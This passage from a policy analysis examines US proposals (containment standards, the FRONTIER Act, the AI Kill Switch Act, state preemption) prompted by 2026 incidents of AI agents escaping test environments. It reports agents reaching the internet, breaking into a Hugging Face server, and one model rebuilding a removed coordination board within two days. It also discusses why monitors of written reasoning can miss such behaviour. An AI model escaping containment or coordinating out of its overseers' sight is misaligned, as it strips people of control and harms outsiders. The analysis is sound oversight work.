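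The proposals so far respond mainly to harm or near misses. One is a containment standard, which would tell developers how to keep agents inside a test environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said in August 2026 that he wanted "explicit containment prescription guidelines" in the FRONTIER Act, according to Defense One. He argued that the bill already assumes containment, because outside organisations would check developers' safeguards.

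A useful standard might require someone outside the test team to try to reach the internet from the test machines before the first run. It might also require a network that blocks every connection the testers have not approved, and require staff to stop all runs when an agent gets past the block. The check addresses mistakes like Anthropic's, and the duty to stop covers escapes through unknown flaws that a one-off check might miss.

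According to Küsters's account of a talk by two OpenAI employees, OpenAI removed the agents' message board and fixed the flaws behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. A standard should therefore require the developer to show that agents can no longer get out or coordinate by any route the developer can find, not only that it has closed the last route they used.

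Küsters notes that a suspicious passage may be easy to recognise in one transcript but hard to find among millions. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 141,000 runs in Anthropic's first review, staff would have had about 1,400 false alarms to check, alongside the six runs that had gone wrong. They could do that over several days afterwards, but not while agents were breaking into a server. By Küsters's account, the first signs that OpenAI's staff could act on came from the company's infrastructure data, not from the agents' written reasoning. A standard would probably do better to require alerts on unexpected network traffic, which is rarer and easier to define than suspicious passages.

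Any list of techniques in a statute would soon be out of date. Congress could instead set the objective and let an agency write and update the technical rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It copies California's definition of "deploy" almost word for word, including the exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. OpenAI's test would therefore not count as deployment under the bill either.

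The incident rules differ more. A developer would have to report "loss of control" of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was killed or hurt. It would have 72 hours to do so after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. As in California, the exception for evaluations applies only to deceptive models, so losing control of an agent during a test would be reportable.

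The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of agents it could still switch off. OpenAI would have trouble arguing this, because California says the company has admitted to losing control of its agents repeatedly. If the unauthorised internet access around 26 May had counted, a report would have been due by 29 May, about six weeks before the break-in. Anthropic's case is less clear, because its models were attacking targets as instructed and the mistake was in the network connection.

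The proposal gives internal use more attention than the state laws do. A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, whereas the state laws require this only for extensive internal use. The developer would also send the Department of Commerce a summary of internal risks every three months. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. That organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. The department could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident.

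The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. "Development" is broad enough to include evaluations. But the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines on the same scale as the state laws do. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met that standard, whereas the California DMV suspended Cruise after a crash that injured one person.

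The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The introduced text lacks the kind of containment standard Subramanyam wants, but it would let the department set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and those requirements could include isolation.

### The state laws the bill would displace

Under Section 9, states could not create "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so most of their content falls within the areas Section 9 lists. Courts would have to decide whether "new" covers any duty beyond the federal ones or only duties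 that states adopt later. Section 9 would ban states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which favours the first reading.

States would keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI should therefore survive, since it relies on nuisance and unfair competition law. The whistleblower rules probably would too, because they protect employees and don't require developers to disclose anything. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties.

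States probably could not require a permit for live-network evaluations. The section on audits covers any requirement that a developer get approval before evaluating a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. California might therefore be unable to require a permit for testing a hacking agent, though it could still require one for testing a car.

The sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). For accidents during tests, replacing state rules with a federal one is not obviously bad, because the federal duty to report a loss of control would be wider than the state duties it replaced. But no state could go further if the federal rule proved inadequate.

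Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since moved away from this approach. On 19 November, she published an outline that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal standard, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. No bill text had followed by late November. Under her outline, Illinois could keep stricter audits, and a state could still require a permit for live-network tests.

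### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

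A proposed House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, although the break-in seems to fit that description. Broadband Breakfast reports that an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which rules out unreleased models.

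Exempting tests makes some sense, because the department would learn little from a report each time red-teamers made a model misbehave. But the exemption could be narrowed to cover only what an agent does inside the test environment, and end when the agent affects a computer outside it. Developers would then have to report a break-in but not ordinary red-teaming.

For incidents it does cover, the bill requires a report within 15 days and sets penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It was before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

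The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats will control the House. But any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to a Semafor report summarised by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

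### Comparing the options

The first row assumes that a state changes its definition of "deploy" and nothing else. The two federal bills appear as introduced.

| Option | Whom it would protect | Cost to testers | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count live-network tests as deployment | Mainly readers of the developer's report | A report for each new model | Unplanned connections, until it is too late to comply |
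| Duties triggered by capability | Anyone a dangerous model might reach | Security and repeated assessments, even for models never released | The test that first reveals the capability |
| Wider incident reporting | Later victims | Log reviews and paperwork | The first break-in, and any that nobody notices |
| Independent investigation | Later victims, including those of other developers | Little, unless there is a serious incident | Incidents that nobody reports |
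| Containment standards | Strangers, before any harm | Slower tests, perhaps less realistic ones | Deliberate connections and released agents |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly later victims | Reports within 72 hours; audits for larger developers | Poor isolation, unless regulations cover it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | People affected by released systems | Almost nothing | Break-ins during structured testing |

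Containment standards fit the 2026 cases best, because most of the outsiders would have been safe if the isolation had worked. The standards also need a reporting duty, since isolation will sometimes fail and other developers can learn from the failure. Together, the two would cost testers more than a transparency report would, but the money would go toward checking networks and reading logs.

A legislature would still have to deal separately with connections that testers make on purpose. A rule requiring isolation without exception would prohibit authorised studies like the one by Lin and colleagues. The standard could allow a live connection when the target's owner has agreed and someone can stop the agents at once, though AISI's test would not have qualified.
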